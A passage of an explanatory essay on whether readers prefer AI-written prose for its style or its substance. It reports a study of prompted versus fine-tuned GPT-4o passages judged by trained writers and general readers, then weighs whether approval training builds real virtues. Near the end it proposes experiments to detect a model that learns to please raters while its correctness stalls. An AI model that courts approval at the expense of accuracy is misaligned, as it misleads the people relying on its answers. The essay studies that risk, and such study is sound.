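The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing the source. They judged either which was better written or which was closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

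| Readers and question | Preference rate for prompted AI | Preference rate for fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The rates for fine-tuned AI are the paper's own predictions. Those for prompted AI are converted from its odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For trained writers judging style, the paper reports an odds ratio of 8.16 for fine-tuned AI, but its predicted preference rate of 74% means odds of about 2.8 to 1. The published ratio is larger because it divides the AI passage's odds of being chosen by the human passage's odds, which in a two-way choice gives the square of the AI passage's odds.

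Trained writers clearly rejected the prompted passages on quality but slightly preferred the fine-tuned ones, a shift of about 1.3 Bradley-Terry units. General readers already preferred the prompted passages on quality, and fine-tuning increased their preference by about 0.55 units. So the default style was a serious handicap with trained writers, and general readers did not like it best either.

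An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages, which were in the default style, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose prompted passages that the detector scored as more AI-like, while general readers showed little or no such aversion. Clichés statistically explained about 16% of the trained writers' aversion, and all the measured features together explained only about 25%.

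The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce passages from books, without using any reader's votes, and its writing became more popular. This is evidence against the idea that raters prefer AI answers only because approval training gave them a style that people like. GPT-4o evidently could already write prose that experts would choose, but this ability didn't show in its usual style. However, it had received approval training earlier, and editors and prize juries had approved of the books.

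The experiment doesn't completely separate style from ability. Fine-tuning removed the chatbot's habits, but it also taught the model how a particular author writes, using far more of the author's work than the 20 excerpts in the human writers' instructions. The prompted passages also came from three models and covered more authors than the fine-tuned ones. Finally, style is a large part of quality in fiction, but a correct medical answer might serve a patient well even if it is full of clichés.

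General readers also agreed little with one another about quality (kappa of 0.08 for the prompted passages and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones), while trained writers agreed much more (0.41 and 0.67). The general readers' 57% is therefore better described as a slight lean among people with very different tastes than as a shared view that the AI passages were better.

### Virtues that approval can teach

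Training on human approval can also make a chatbot more useful, because raters have good reasons to reward completeness and patience. Someone who has hit their head is better off knowing all the warning signs than just two of them. A person who doesn't understand an explanation is better off with an adviser who will explain it a third time. In the invented example above, rewarding length made answers more accurate because the longer answers were already better.

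Training a model to win approval isn't a reason to discount its answers, since teachers and doctors also learn partly from how people react to them. The training is a problem if the habits it produces don't help when nobody checks the facts, or if it pushes those habits so far that they stop helping.

If a quality really makes answers better, experts should value it too, but their judgments are mixed. Trained writers disliked AI's default style and senior ophthalmologists disliked an AI's comprehensive answers, while diabetes specialists favored GPT-5.1's answers.

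A more direct test would save copies of one model at several stages of training, have each copy answer the same medical questions, and ask blinded raters to compare the answers with those of physicians. Specialists with an answer key would separately score the advice for correctness and completeness. The preference rate and the specialists' scores should rise together if training improves the answers, but if it teaches the model to please raters, the preference rate should keep rising after the scores have leveled off or begun to fall. This resembles Wen and colleagues' design, which would be worth repeating with sound code and a current model.

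Researchers could also train a second copy of the model on outcomes instead of raters' votes, rewarding it when patients remember the instructions correctly or when a diagnosis proves right. If this copy also learned to write long, patient and well-organized answers, that would be evidence that those features help people. If its answers became brief and plain, it would seem more likely that the usual style mainly pleases raters.

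An easier experiment would require no training. Researchers could shorten an AI's answer to the length of the expert's in two ways. One version would lose its headings, sympathy and repetition but keep every fact and warning. The other would keep the pleasant presentation but lose some of the facts and warnings. Raters would then compare each version with the expert's answer. If raters had preferred the AI's original answer for its completeness, the version with missing facts and warnings should lose more votes. If they had preferred it for its style, the plainer version should lose more.
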